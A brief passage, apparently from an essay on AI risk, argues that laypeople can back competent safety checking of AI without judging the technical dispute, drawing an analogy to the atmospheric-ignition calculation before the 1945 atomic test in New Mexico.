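A layperson can support that kind of checking without first deciding who is right about AI. In 1945, hardly anyone in New Mexico could have judged an argument about whether an atomic test would ignite the nitrogen in the air, but they still needed somebody competent to do the calculation before the test.
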